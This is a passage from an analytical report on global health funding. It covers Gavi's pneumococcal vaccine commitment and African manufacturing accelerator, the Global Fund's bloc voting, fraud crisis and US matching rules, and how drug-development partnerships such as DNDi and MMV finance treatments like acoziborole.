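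A company could not count on selling all these doses. UNICEF had to order only 20 per cent of the promised yearly quantity in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. For a company that promised 30 million doses a year, that came to 13.5 million doses, worth $94.5 million at $7 each, or about 7 per cent of the income it might hope for. Beyond that, UNICEF bought only what countries wanted and Gavi could fund. The donors had guaranteed the price but only a small share of the sales, so manufacturers still bore most of the risk that countries would be slow to introduce the vaccine.

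### Uptake, shortages and a third supplier

Sixty of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine by 2016, when deliveries exceeded 160 million doses a year. By 2018 it reached nearly half of the young children in Gavi's countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues put the total at more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF Access Campaign, 2020) noted that the scheme had aimed to prevent 7 million child deaths by 2030, so it had achieved about a tenth of its goal after a decade. Slow progress was to be expected while countries were still introducing the vaccine, but the gap is very large.

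Demand sometimes exceeded the quantities Gavi had put out to tender. The scheme also missed many of the children who most needed protection. A country could join only if at least 70 per cent of its children already received the routine vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which excluded some countries with the weakest health systems. India, by far the largest country in the scheme, did not start using the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states.

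GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers for a decade. The Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019 and agreed in June 2020 to supply its vaccine at $2 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). That was 43 per cent below the original $3.50. GSK and Pfizer had by then cut their prices to $2.90. The subsidy reserved for later entrants, $262 million of which was still uncommitted in early 2020, may have helped to attract the Serum Institute. But the institute had also received substantial push funding, so its entry can't be attributed to the subsidy alone.

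### Would it have happened anyway?

The scheme had no control group, and Kremer and colleagues say they lack a "valid counterfactual". They don't know when companies would have finished the vaccines without the commitment, or what the companies would have charged. All three economists also sat on the expert group that helped to design the scheme, so they were assessing their own work.

Their best evidence is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over much the same period without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did, and rotavirus vaccine was in shorter supply. The economists calculate that if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer babies would have received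 it and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

That is a little under half of the children immunised. If deaths fell in proportion, the commitment would have saved roughly 300,000 of the 700,000 lives, and the rest would have been saved without it.

Even this lower figure depends on a single comparison, with rotavirus vaccine. The economists considered five other vaccines and rejected them for sensible reasons, such as that three were older products and another was for older children. But rotavirus and pneumococcal vaccines differ in more than their funding, so the subsidy may not explain the whole five-year gap. The economists also count from 2008 for pneumococcal vaccine, although an earlier version already existed, which probably makes the catch-up look faster than it was.

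The commitment was probably a good use of money, though a cheaper version might have done as well. By early 2020 companies had secured about $1.24 billion of the fund. Divided by 12 million years of healthy life, that is about $100 per healthy year, on top of the ordinary price of the vaccine. If the subsidy caused only a quarter of the faster uptake, the figure rises to about $400. Both figures are below WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective programme, which was one year's average income per person, or $1,638 in Gavi's countries in 2009.

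### The dispute over price

MSF campaigned for the companies to charge $5 for the three doses a child needs, less than half the original pre-subsidy price of $10.50. Other activists argued that the price of $3.50 per dose was more than a dose cost to make. The scheme's first stated objective was to speed up research, so critics could fairly ask why donors should pay a premium for vaccines already in late-stage trials.

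Kremer and colleagues reply that the right test is the lowest price at which a company will take part, which may be much higher than the cost of manufacture. The subsidy might not cover the whole cost of a new factory, and a company may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose, and the US government $137.

They also argue that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much. They assume that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 saves donors $1.50 per dose. If they can buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $500, that saving buys 1.50 ÷ 500 = 0.003 years. If the company refuses the lower price, donors lose the 0.063 years but keep the dose's full cost of $3.55, which buys 0.007 years elsewhere. The net loss is about 0.056 years. The lower offer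 is therefore worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 0.003 ÷ 0.056, or about 5 per cent.

The risk donors should tolerate depends on what else they could buy. It is only 1.5 per cent if the alternative costs $1,638 for each year of healthy life, but 25 per cent if it costs $150. The $150 case may be closest to Gavi's choice, since it could have spent the savings on other cheap vaccines. The economists concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. Both companies kept their price at $2.90, although one probably had much higher costs than the other. MSF's complaint therefore has some merit, even if nobody could have been sure of it in 2009.

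The economists think the scheme should have been more generous to the poorest countries, which had to contribute $0.20 a dose. They calculate that an increase of less than 5 per cent in the number of children vaccinated would have been enough to justify dropping this charge, even with the $150 alternative. Including India could have raised the number by 53 per cent, so a one-in-eleven chance of bringing it in early would have justified making the vaccine free for everyone.

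### Why governments liked paying on delivery

The commitment paid only on delivery, so ministers would not have to defend money spent on a vaccine that failed. If the Gates Foundation had offered a prize instead of a grant for the hand-held laboratory in Grand Challenges, the inventors and their backers would have taken the loss. Governments also did not have to pick a company, and they could pay the World Bank on a fixed schedule or as the money fell due.

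Gavi made a related commitment in November 2026 to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola. According to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026), supply depends on clinical trial results and regulatory approval.

The drawback is that companies must raise the money first, which is much easier for Pfizer than for a new firm. Donors also have to describe the result they want before anyone has produced it. They could do this well for pneumococcal vaccines because a licensed vaccine already provided a standard for the immune response, and doctors knew which strains were killing children. A first malaria vaccine would have had no such benchmark. Companies may also lobby for a specification that suits their own product and excludes a competitor's.

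Charging countries a small amount for a vaccine gives donors some protection against a bad specification. If a vaccine meets every written standard but health ministries won't pay even a few cents for it, donors spend nothing. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes. The charge was less useful for pneumococcal vaccine because its value was already clear, which is partly why Kremer and colleagues would have dropped the charge.

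### The African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator

In June 2024 Gavi launched a second large pull fund, the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which will run for ten years. Africa has 20 per cent of the world's people but makes about 0.1 per cent of its vaccines, and during the Covid-19 pandemic African countries had to wait behind richer buyers. The African Union wants the continent to make 60 per cent of the vaccines it needs by 2040.

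The Accelerator pays for vaccines made in Africa, whereas the pneumococcal fund aimed to increase supply wherever the vaccine was made. Gavi's *AVMA+ Addendum to Key Terms* (2026) lists two kinds of payment. A manufacturer receives $10 million to $25 million when WHO approves a priority vaccine, such as one against malaria or cholera. It then receives $0.30 to $0.50 for each dose it delivers after winning a UNICEF tender. Companies that only fill vials with imported vaccine receive the lower rates. No company can receive more than $250 million in these payments.

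Suppose an African company makes a malaria vaccine from start to finish for 40 cents a dose more than an Indian competitor. The 50-cent payment lets it match the competitor's price. If it sells 20 million doses a year, it receives $10 million a year in per-dose payments, on top of a first payment of $20 million. But it receives no per-dose payments if it loses the tender, and children benefit little more from its vaccine than from the imported one unless a future crisis cuts off imports.

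By December 2025, 18 manufacturers had expressed interest, against a target of five, and companies had agreed 13 technology transfers, according to Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* (2025). Gavi expected only three African manufacturers to win WHO approval within five years. Slow regulators had delayed the first payment to late 2026, and Gavi's budget cuts had reduced the number of doses it planned to buy.

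Donors had pledged about $176 million more than the $1 billion that Gavi's board had approved for the fund. Gavi considered moving the surplus to its main programmes, which were short of money, but the donors' contracts largely prevented this. By July 2026 the surplus had reached $189 million, and that month the board set aside $139 million of it to buy up to 70 million doses of African-made vaccines, at about $2 each. The purchases serve the fund's purpose and also add to Gavi's general supply. They give manufacturers some of the guaranteed demand that the pneumococcal contract had mostly left out.

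The other $50 million goes to WHO, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and the African Medicines Agency, partly to speed up approvals. Gavi is also working with MedAccess, a British social finance company, on ways to get money to manufacturers before they have earned it. Both measures suggest that payment on delivery alone was not enough for a new industry. In July, Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reported that Gavi still expected to make the first payment in the second half of the year. Gavi (2026) says the first subsidised vaccines could come into use in 2027.

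## The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria

The Global Fund, which began in 2002, pays for medicines, tests, mosquito nets and health workers in more than 130 countries. It gives countries grants for programmes they plan themselves, whereas the pneumococcal scheme paid companies for doses. It supplies nearly two-thirds of all international funding for tuberculosis, more than half for malaria and more than a quarter for HIV, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). The Global Fund (2026) estimates that it has helped to save 72 million lives, but this estimate has the same weakness as Gavi's.

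Governments have supplied nearly all of that money. The Global Fund's *Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists payments that add up to $85.5 billion by November 2026:

| Donor | Paid, $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All governments and the European Commission | 79.5 | 93% |
| United States alone | 29.4 | 34% |
| France alone | 9.0 | 10% |
| United Kingdom alone | 7.8 | 9% |
| Germany alone | 6.8 | 8% |
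| All private donors | 5.3 | 6% |
| Gates Foundation alone | 3.9 | 5% |
| Separate facility for malaria medicines | 0.5 | 1% |
| Debt swaps | 0.3 | Under 1% |

In a debt swap, a creditor such as Germany cancels part of what a poorer country owes, and that country instead puts money into health programmes through the Global Fund.

The Gates Foundation is a much smaller partner in the Global Fund than in polio eradication. If it left, the other donors could replace its contribution by paying about 5 per cent more, compared with about 52 per cent more if the United States left.

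### Two blocs, each with a veto

The board has 20 voting members, ten in a donor bloc and ten in an implementer bloc. The donor bloc has eight seats for governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The implementer bloc, which represents the people who run and use the programmes, has seven seats for governments of developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and one for communities affected by the diseases. If the board can't reach consensus, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each bloc, according to the bylaws as amended in May 2022 (Global Fund, 2022).

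Suppose all 20 members vote on a plan to move money from HIV to malaria. The plan needs two-thirds of each ten-member bloc, which means at least seven donors and seven implementers. If everyone in one bloc supports it but only six members of the other do, it fails with 16 of the 20 votes. On Gavi's mixed board, which has no blocs, an 80 per cent majority would be enough to pass it.

Any four members of a bloc can therefore stop a decision. If only six attend, the minimum for a quorum, three can.

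The United States has its own seat, while Canada, Switzerland and Australia share one, according to the Global Fund's *Constituencies*. The US has provided 34 per cent of the money but has 5 per cent of the votes, and it needs three allies in the donor bloc to block a motion. In the other bloc, the seven governments have exactly enough votes to carry a motion without the three NGO and community members, but if one government disagrees, the other six need at least one of those three.

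The communities' representative must be living with HIV or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Governments do not always speak for these people. Where sex work, drug use or homosexuality is a crime, a health minister may not want to pay for services that reach the people at highest risk of HIV. The communities' representative and the two NGO members need only one government's support to block a motion.

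Private foundations share a single seat on the board. The Gates Foundation has given 75 per cent of the money from private donors, and more than 30 times as much as the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a London charity. Gates probably has more say than any other foundation in how their representative votes, but it can't block a decision without the votes of three other members of the donor bloc.

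### From a country's request to the last payment

The board first decides how much money is available and sets the rules for dividing it. The fund's staff then write to each country to say how much it can expect for each disease. The amount depends mainly on the country's income and how common the disease is there.

A national committee, called a Country Coordinating Mechanism, writes the funding request. Its members come from ministries, NGOs and affected communities, and donor governments often take part. The committee makes choices such as whether to treat more patients or prevent more infections, and it nominates organisations to manage the money.

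Independent experts on the Technical Review Panel assess the plan and make a recommendation. They can ask for changes, but they do not decide how much a country gets. The staff negotiate the contract, and the board gives final approval. The board can decide without a meeting, in which case a grant goes ahead unless four members of one bloc object. A proposal to refuse a grant stands unless four members of each bloc object. Four donors can therefore block a grant by themselves, but even ten implementers can't overturn a refusal unless at least four donors also object to it.

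The fund pays in instalments. Grant recipients report their results, such as the number of people on treatment, and a local agent, often an accounting firm, checks them. If the results are poor, the fund's staff can reduce or delay the next payment. Most of the money arrives before the results, so clinics don't have to borrow as companies did under the pneumococcal scheme. But the fund can't easily cut or delay payments to a failing HIV programme, because patients need their medicine every day.

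The Global Fund's *Governance Handbook* (2012) lists supporting programmes that grow out of national plans among the fund's founding principles. In practice, countries set priorities within limits that the board and staff have tightened. For grants in 2027–2029, the fund adopted six "strategic shifts", including more money for the poorest countries and more treatment in general clinics. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) describes the review panel's assessment of how the first funding requests responded to these shifts. The countries that submitted them had about three months to prepare, which left little time to dispute the shifts.

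The Global Fund does not let donor governments earmark money for particular countries or programmes, according to its *Government and Public Donors* (2026). The Gates Foundation has more freedom. It has made a main pledge of $912 million for the current period and separate pledges for programmes it supports alongside the fund, according to the Global Fund's *Gates Foundation*.

In October 2026 the board also approved a Malaria Impact Accelerator to attract additional restricted money (Global Fund, 2026). A precedent is the separate facility for malaria medicines, to which Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and the health agency Unitaid paid $537 million between 2008 and 2016. If donors give the accelerator money they would otherwise have given without conditions, the board will have less power to choose between diseases.

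### The crisis of 2011 and 2012

The fund has an inspector general who reports directly to the board, and it publishes the inspector's findings. In January 2011 the Associated Press drew on them for a story about fraud in several African countries, including Mali and Zambia. Up to two-thirds of the money in some grants had been lost. The fund replied that it was trying to recover $34 million, about 0.3 per cent of the $13 billion it had paid out. That figure covered only losses the inspector had already found, so the true total was probably higher.

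Germany and Sweden suspended their payments. Festus Mogae, a former president of Botswana, and Michael Leavitt, a former US health secretary, led an outside review of the fund's financial controls. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* records that the board then replaced its four standing committees with three and set up a group of chairs to coordinate them.

In November 2011 the board cancelled its eleventh round of grants because it did not expect to have enough money, and offered countries only limited support to keep essential services running. In January 2012 Gabriel Jaramillo, a former banker, became general manager, and the executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, announced his resignation. The same week, Bill Gates announced a promissory note for $750 million, a binding promise that the fund could turn into cash when it needed to. The note was worth about a quarter of what governments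 were paying each year, so it helped with the shortage of money as well as with the fund's reputation, although it did not bring back the cancelled round.

The payment records suggest that publishing the findings did less lasting damage than the economic crisis in Europe. Germany paid €600 million for 2011–2013, almost exactly what it had paid for the previous three years, and Sweden paid 9 per cent more in its own currency. Italy and Spain, which had severe debt problems, still owe $483 million of their pledges for 2008–2010 and paid nothing for 2011–2013. Total government payments rose by 6 per cent between the two periods, but only because the United States paid a third more; the other governments together paid 6 per cent less.

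Openness still hurt the Fund. Government payments grew from about $2.3 billion a year in 2006–2007 to $3 billion in 2008–2010, then rose only to $3.2 billion in 2011–2013. No one can say how much of the slowdown came from the fraud story. Aid agencies that published less about their own losses avoided similar headlines, which gave them little reason to become more open.

But donors would have had much more reason to distrust the fund if it had hidden the reports and a journalist had found them. Governments that had stopped paying could see from the published reports what the fund needed to fix, and could use later reports to check whether it had. Transparency probably hurt the fund in 2011 and then helped it recover. Government payments reached $10.9 billion for 2014–2016. The board's commitment to openness is harder to judge, because it dismissed the inspector general in November 2012, saying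 his performance had been unsatisfactory.

### The limit on American money

A 2003 US law limited US contributions to 33 per cent of the fund's total, and Congress renewed the limit several times. The US share of all payments so far is slightly higher, probably because Congress provided an extra $3.5 billion in 2021 for the fund's response to Covid-19. The latest US pledge similarly requires other donors to give at least $2 for every $1 from the US, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States*.

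Like the India Alliance's fixed ratio, this can magnify a cut. If the US has pledged as much as the ratio allows and another donor withdraws $100 million, the fund can lose $150 million.

The US pledged $4.6 billion for 2026–2028, but the full amount depends on other donors giving $9.2 billion. By November 2026 they had pledged about $8.1 billion, enough to release only about $4 billion of the US money. Unless they find another $1.1 billion, the fund could lose more than $500 million from the US. However, the US has not insisted that each payment be matched as it falls due, and had already paid $1.8 billion, compared with $1.2 billion from all other donors.

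The ratio explains only part of the US shortfall in the previous period. The US pledged $6 billion for 2023–2025 but had paid just $3.1 billion by November 2026. Other donors had paid $9 billion, which would have allowed the US to pay about $4.5 billion under the two-to-one ratio. This suggests that the US could have paid about $1.4 billion more, though the estimate is rough because the legal limit covered contributions over many years. The American advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight, in its *Friends statement on the U.S. commitment to the Global Fund*, urged the government to keep its earlier promise, for which Congress had appropriated nearly $2 billion.

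### Smaller grants and earlier exits

The funding shortfall affected countries before their grants had ended. Devex reported that the fund planned to cut $1.4 billion from grants it had already awarded. The US owes about 80 per cent of the $3.5 billion that governments have yet to pay for 2023–2025. A Global Fund board paper described continuing talks with donors to find out why several had not paid in full.

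The fund wanted $18 billion for 2026–2028. A summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 raised $11.34 billion, and later pledges took the total to about $12.7 billion, or 70 per cent of the target. Nine of the ten largest donors reduced their pledges. France cut its pledge by 59 per cent in euros, and Japan roughly halved its own. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* reported that the European Commission planned to spread €700 million over four years instead of three, and linked the smaller American pledge to the government's "America First" policy.

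Even so, the American pledge surprised people in global health, because the US had promised Gavi nothing five months earlier. One reason for the pledge may have been lenacapavir, a new HIV prevention drug made by the American company Gilead. The US and the Global Fund are working with Gilead to supply it to poorer countries, and 49,000 people had received it by the end of June 2026, according to the Global Fund (2026).

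The board has approved $10.78 billion in grants to countries for 2027–2029. *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 61 programmes across 35 countries, each for one disease in one country, are due to move from the fund's grants to domestic funding. Mark Dybul, who led the fund from 2013 to 2017 and returns as executive director in early 2027, thinks countries have 12 to 18 months to prepare. Avahan's experience suggests that even 12 months could be enough for an orderly handover, but also shows that a government may stop paying later.

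In July 2026 the board agreed to let countries that pay for their own medicines buy them through the fund's bulk purchasing system. Some countries that can't pay in advance will be able to get temporary finance. Buying through the fund should preserve the low prices of large orders, but it won't help a country whose government doesn't buy enough medicine. NGOs on the board wanted the staff to do much more to prepare countries to exit from the fund's support. Aidspan, a watchdog that follows the fund, attributed the pressure for faster exits partly to the US in *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) and warned that African countries would carry more of the risk.

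### Closer to Gavi, but no merger

Gavi and the Global Fund share a building in Geneva and help many of the same countries. New malaria vaccines, and possible tuberculosis vaccines, have increased the overlap in their work. A health ministry may have to deal with two sets of applications, reports and payment dates. Both organisations now have less money for staff.

The chief executives of Gavi and the Global Fund set up a joint task force in June 2025 to consider options ranging from shared office services to structural changes. In December, Gavi's board and two of the Global Fund's committees told the task force to concentrate on practical help for countries and give any merger a low priority (Global Fund, 2026). Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, still told Devex in January 2026 that "anything is theoretically possible". By October, Dybul was arguing in an interview that stronger national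 health systems mattered more than mergers in Geneva (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Dismissing Geneva Mergers, Global Fund’s Dybul Wants To Focus On Country Capacity*).

A merger with Gavi would save some administrative costs, but the two organisations raise money on different schedules, and the Global Fund supports more than twice as many countries. They would also have to agree on one board. Implementers on the Global Fund's board would lose their separate veto if the new board followed Gavi's rules, and any four of them could vote down a merger on those terms.

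The two organisations have made more progress on practical work. They have identified places where families could collect mosquito nets when they bring children for vaccination, and they are studying joint management offices in Guinea, Chad and Malawi. In July the Global Fund's board made tuberculosis the immediate priority, so that countries can prepare to pay for new vaccines and deliver them alongside existing tests and treatment.

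## Product development partnerships for malaria, neglected diseases and HIV

The Global Fund can only buy medicines that already exist, and companies have little reason to develop drugs for people who can't pay for them. In the late 1990s charities and governments began to set up product development partnerships (PDPs), non-profit organisations that use public and charitable money to develop medicines and vaccines with companies and universities. PDPs mostly use push funding, so their donors bear the cost of failures, which companies bore under the pneumococcal scheme.

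This section compares three product development partnerships (PDPs): Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), and IAVI, which has sought an HIV vaccine since 1996. Since 2010, PDPs have together delivered more than 79 medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests to 2.4 billion people, according to DNDi's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### How a PDP works

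A PDP holds a portfolio of candidate drugs and pays others to test and make them. At the end of 2025, DNDi had 33 research projects and 14 projects to get finished treatments to patients. It worked with 212 institutions in 47 countries, and its partners had 2.5 people working on these projects for each DNDi staff member. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) explains that it advances money to research partners, who must account for it, and pays contractors as they reach agreed milestones. DNDi can therefore stop a project after any stage without having paid for the next.

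An invented example shows why stopping matters:

| Stage | Cost, € million | Chance of passing | Share of candidates that reach it | Average cost per candidate, € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for human trials | 3 | 50% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Safety trial in volunteers | 4 | 60% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Small trial in patients | 8 | 40% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Large trial in patients | 25 | 70% | 12% | 3.0 |

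Developing a drug that passes every stage costs €40 million, but only 8.4 per cent of candidates pass them all. The average candidate costs €10.4 million, so each approved drug costs 10.4 ÷ 0.084, or about €124 million, including the failures. If the PDP let every candidate that failed the small trial go on to the large one, and they all failed again, the figure would rise to about €177 million. In an early brochure, MMV promised "quick termination" of projects that missed their milestones, which is easier for an organisation with dozens of candidates than for a laboratory with one.

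The PDP also negotiates prices before it pays for the expensive trials. A company that brings a compound usually wants to keep the patent, so the PDP can ask in return for low prices in poor countries and the right to take the compound elsewhere if the company loses interest. CEPI, which funds epidemic vaccines, has tried to write similar terms into its contracts.

### Acoziborole, from compound library to clinic

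Sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread in rural Africa, is almost always fatal without treatment. Twenty years ago the usual drug for its late stage was an arsenic derivative that killed one patient in twenty. DNDi and its partners replaced it in 2009 with a combination of two existing drugs, but patients still needed infusions in hospital. Their next treatment, fexinidazole, was a ten-day course of pills. DNDi had identified the compound in 2005, and the European Medicines Agency gave a positive opinion on it in 2018. In 2023 the agency extended that opinion to the rarer, faster form of the disease found in eastern and southern Africa.

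Acoziborole treats sleeping sickness with a single dose of three tablets. Researchers found a promising compound in 2009 in the chemical library of Anacor, an American company. DNDi paid the research company Scynexis and Pace University to improve it, then tested its safety in volunteers. Sanofi, the French drug company, joined as industrial partner. The national sleeping sickness programmes of the Democratic Republic of Congo and Guinea helped run the main trial, which reported in 2022. The drug cured up to 96 per cent of patients. The trial had only 208 patients and no comparison group because the disease had become so rare. But untreated patients hardly ever recover, so chance can't explain the result.

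Sanofi (2026) announced the European agency's positive opinion on acoziborole on 27 February. The Democratic Republic of Congo approved the drug in June for patients aged 12 and over who weigh at least 40 kilograms, according to DNDi. Sanofi will donate it to WHO, and patients will pay nothing. In November, 150 health workers in two Congolese provinces finished training to use it, as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported. Small children still need infusions and lumbar punctures. DNDi has also tested acoziborole in children, and the Access to Medicine Foundation, which monitors drug companies, has urged Sanofi not to delay their access. Laboratory tests by Kaiser (2026), in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, suggest it should also work against the rarer form of the disease.

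African countries reported nearly 40,000 cases of the common form of sleeping sickness in 1998 and about 600 in 2024. DNDi spent €4.9 million on acoziborole in 2025, or about €8,000 per case reported in 2024. That would be poor value for treatment alone, so the case for the drug depends on finding and curing the last patients in remote villages to prevent the disease from returning as it did in the 1990s.

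### The cost of a medicine

DNDi spent about €888 million from its creation to the end of 2025. It called acoziborole its 14th treatment, so the average was €63 million per treatment, including spending on failures, offices and drugs still in development. DNDi has since raised the count to 17 on its website, which would lower the average to €52 million.

Most of these treatments combine or reformulate old ones, so neither average is a good guide to the cost of a new drug. In 2019 DNDi estimated that an improved version of an existing drug costs €4 million to €32 million, and a wholly new one €60 million to €190 million, including failures. Acoziborole is the first new drug from DNDi's own programme for improving compounds, after more than 20 years.

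Drug companies often put the cost of developing a new medicine above $1 billion, but that usually includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, which DNDi leaves out. DNDi's partners also declared €16.3 million in free goods, services and joint funding in 2025, equal to almost a third of DNDi's own spending. PDPs are probably cheaper than companies, but by much less than these figures suggest.

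### Founders, funders and rules

| | MMV | DNDi | IAVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1999 | 2003 | 1996 |
| Founders or first funders | Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands, the World Bank, the Rockefeller Foundation | Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a WHO research programme, Malaysia's health ministry, public institutes in Brazil, India and Kenya, the Institut Pasteur | The Rockefeller Foundation and others |
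| Largest funders | Gates Foundation, roughly half | Britain 22%, Gates Foundation 15%, MSF 11% | US government and Gates Foundation |
| Who picks projects | Managers, advised by outside scientists | Board, advised by outside scientists | Managers, advised by outside scientists |
| Patents and prices | Companies usually keep patents but supply countries with malaria at low prices | Research is open unless there is a strong reason to restrict it; contracts set terms on price | Companies may keep patents but must supply poor countries affordably |

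MMV's first funders gave it $4 million in 1999, according to Devex's *Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV)*. Five months later the Gates Foundation gave it $25 million over five years (Gates Foundation, *MMV Medicines for Malaria Venture*, 2000). MMV therefore became the Gates Foundation's main vehicle for malaria drugs within its first year. Further grants followed, including $137 million from the Gates Foundation in 2005. MMV's other donors kept some oversight. In 2005 five of them and the Gates Foundation jointly commissioned a review of its work (Fairlamb, Bragman and colleagues, *Independent Review of Medicines for Malaria Venture*, 2005), which spared MMV six separate evaluations.

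MMV has reached far more people than DNDi's work on sleeping sickness could. MMV and the Swiss company Novartis developed a sweet, dissolvable version of the malaria drug Coartem for children, and Novartis has supplied hundreds of millions of courses since 2009. The partners then made a version for babies under five kilograms, who had been getting tablets meant for older children. Switzerland approved it in 2025 through a procedure that helps eight African countries approve it too, according to Swiss TPH's *Swissmedic approves first malaria treatment for newborns*. Barrie and Debbarma (2026) reported in *Novartis secures pair of regulatory wins for skin disease and malaria treatments* that WHO also approved it in April 2026.

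The newest combination, GanLum, matters because malaria parasites are becoming resistant to artemisinin, the basis of today's standard treatments. It pairs an older drug, lumefantrine, with ganaplacide, which attacks the parasite in a new way. Novartis found ganaplacide's class of compounds by screening 2.3 million chemicals, according to EDCTP's *KALUMA trial confirms safety and efficacy of next-generation malaria therapy*. The KALUMA trial compared GanLum with Coartem's two ingredients in 1,688 adults and children in 12 African countries. Swiss TPH's *Promising Non-Artemisinin Malaria Drug Succeeds in Phase III Trial* reports cure rates of 97.4 per cent for GanLum and 94.0 per cent for the standard treatment. GanLum was at least as good where the standard treatment still works, and it should be much better where that treatment fails. Novartis has been seeking approval for GanLum.

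Healthcare Outlook's *Medicines for Malaria Venture* reported that an economic study in *The Lancet Global Health* put the health benefits of MMV's work at 13 times the money invested. Policy Cures Research estimated a return of 405 to one on all neglected disease research, counting products that don't exist yet. The roughly thirtyfold gap comes from what the economists chose to count rather than from MMV performing worse than its field, so neither ratio should carry much weight in a decision about funding.

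### Did DNDi's donor limit make it independent?

DNDi says it lets no donor provide more than a quarter of its budget, so that it can work "where the needs are greatest". In 2015 it described the limit more loosely, as "around 25%". Under the limit, a donor can give at most a third of what all the others give together. If the others withdraw €3 million, a donor at the limit has to give €1 million less, so DNDi loses €4 million in total.

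In practice, the limit has rarely held back funding. DNDi's income in 2025 was €48.5 million. The Gates Foundation gave €3.8 million of it and could have given about €11 million more without exceeding the limit. Britain, the largest donor, could have given almost €4 million more.

The rule might have cost DNDi a great deal if the Gates Foundation had wanted to support it as generously as MMV. In November 2024 the foundation gave MMV $180 million over 59 months, which is about €32 million a year, or 60 per cent of what DNDi spends on all its diseases. Under the rule, DNDi could have accepted less than half of such an offer. But there is no sign that it ever received one, and malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, would attract more money than sleeping sickness whatever the funding rules.

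DNDi grew more slowly than it had planned. A business plan aimed for 11 to 13 treatments by 2018, but DNDi had eight by the end of that year. Drug development often takes longer than planned, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the limit.

The limit's clearest benefit is that it protects against the loss of a donor. If Britain left, other income would have to grow by 24 per cent to replace its contribution. MMV's other donors would have to roughly double their contributions if the Gates Foundation left.

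It does much less to keep donors from choosing projects, because it applies to the whole budget and donors can still earmark their gifts. The Gates Foundation provided 8 per cent of DNDi's income in 2025 but half the money for acoziborole. Wellcome paid for 63 per cent of the work on a group of new drugs against leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. In 2025 the Gates Foundation also cut a grant for work on river blindness and related worm diseases from $8.2 million to $2 million, and DNDi's spending on worm diseases fell by a fifth.

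DNDi's earmarked grants fell by 26 per cent in 2025, while its unrestricted gifts rose by 7 per cent. All the unrestricted government money came from Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and MSF added €2 million. These four donors probably do more for DNDi's freedom to choose its diseases than the 25 per cent rule does. That freedom is fragile, because Britain was cutting foreign aid and by the end of 2025 had committed only about another €11 million, little more than a year's support.

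MMV, by contrast, has a $180 million grant "to develop new drugs to prevent and treat malaria", which covers almost everything it does. Its scientists can move that money from a weak drug to a better one, but not to another disease. The Gates Foundation also makes narrower grants to MMV, such as $4.8 million in June 2026 for a machine learning platform to speed up drug discovery. A PDP may have more scientific freedom with one dominant donor that has broad aims than with a dozen donors who each choose a drug, but it could lose that freedom if the dominant donor changed its mind.

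### Patents, prices and company subsidies

DNDi's patent policy, written in 2003, treats research as open unless there is a specific reason to close it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, full openness caused an unexpected problem for COVID Moonshot, a project that published its results immediately and without patents. Chemists around the world sent it more than 18,000 designs for an antiviral drug, but no manufacturer or funder would pay to develop the compounds, for fear that a competitor would patent a small change and take control.

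DNDi and its partners therefore patented a later compound from the project themselves. They claimed only enough to stop anyone else from monopolising it, and plan to license it to several manufacturers. The SNP Consortium had filed patent applications for a similar reason, but it could leave its data for anyone to use. A drug, however, needs an investor to spend tens of millions on trials, and that investor wants to know who will control the result.

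Ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug, shows how a contract can keep a drug's price low. Presidio, the American company that discovered it, let DNDi develop it, and the Egyptian manufacturer Pharco promised an affordable price. Malaysia approved it in 2021 for use with another drug, at $300 to $500 for a 12-week course. Some countries had been paying nearly $100,000 for existing treatments. Cheap generic versions of those treatments have since appeared in many places, so the contract does not account for the whole difference.

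Critics object that PDPs subsidise drug companies. Donors pay for the risky trials, and the company may get the patent, a better reputation and sometimes a valuable reward. In the United States, a company that wins approval for a drug against a tropical disease can receive a voucher for faster review of another drug, and can sell it. Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for Coartem, which it had already been selling abroad for years, so the voucher did not lead to a new drug.

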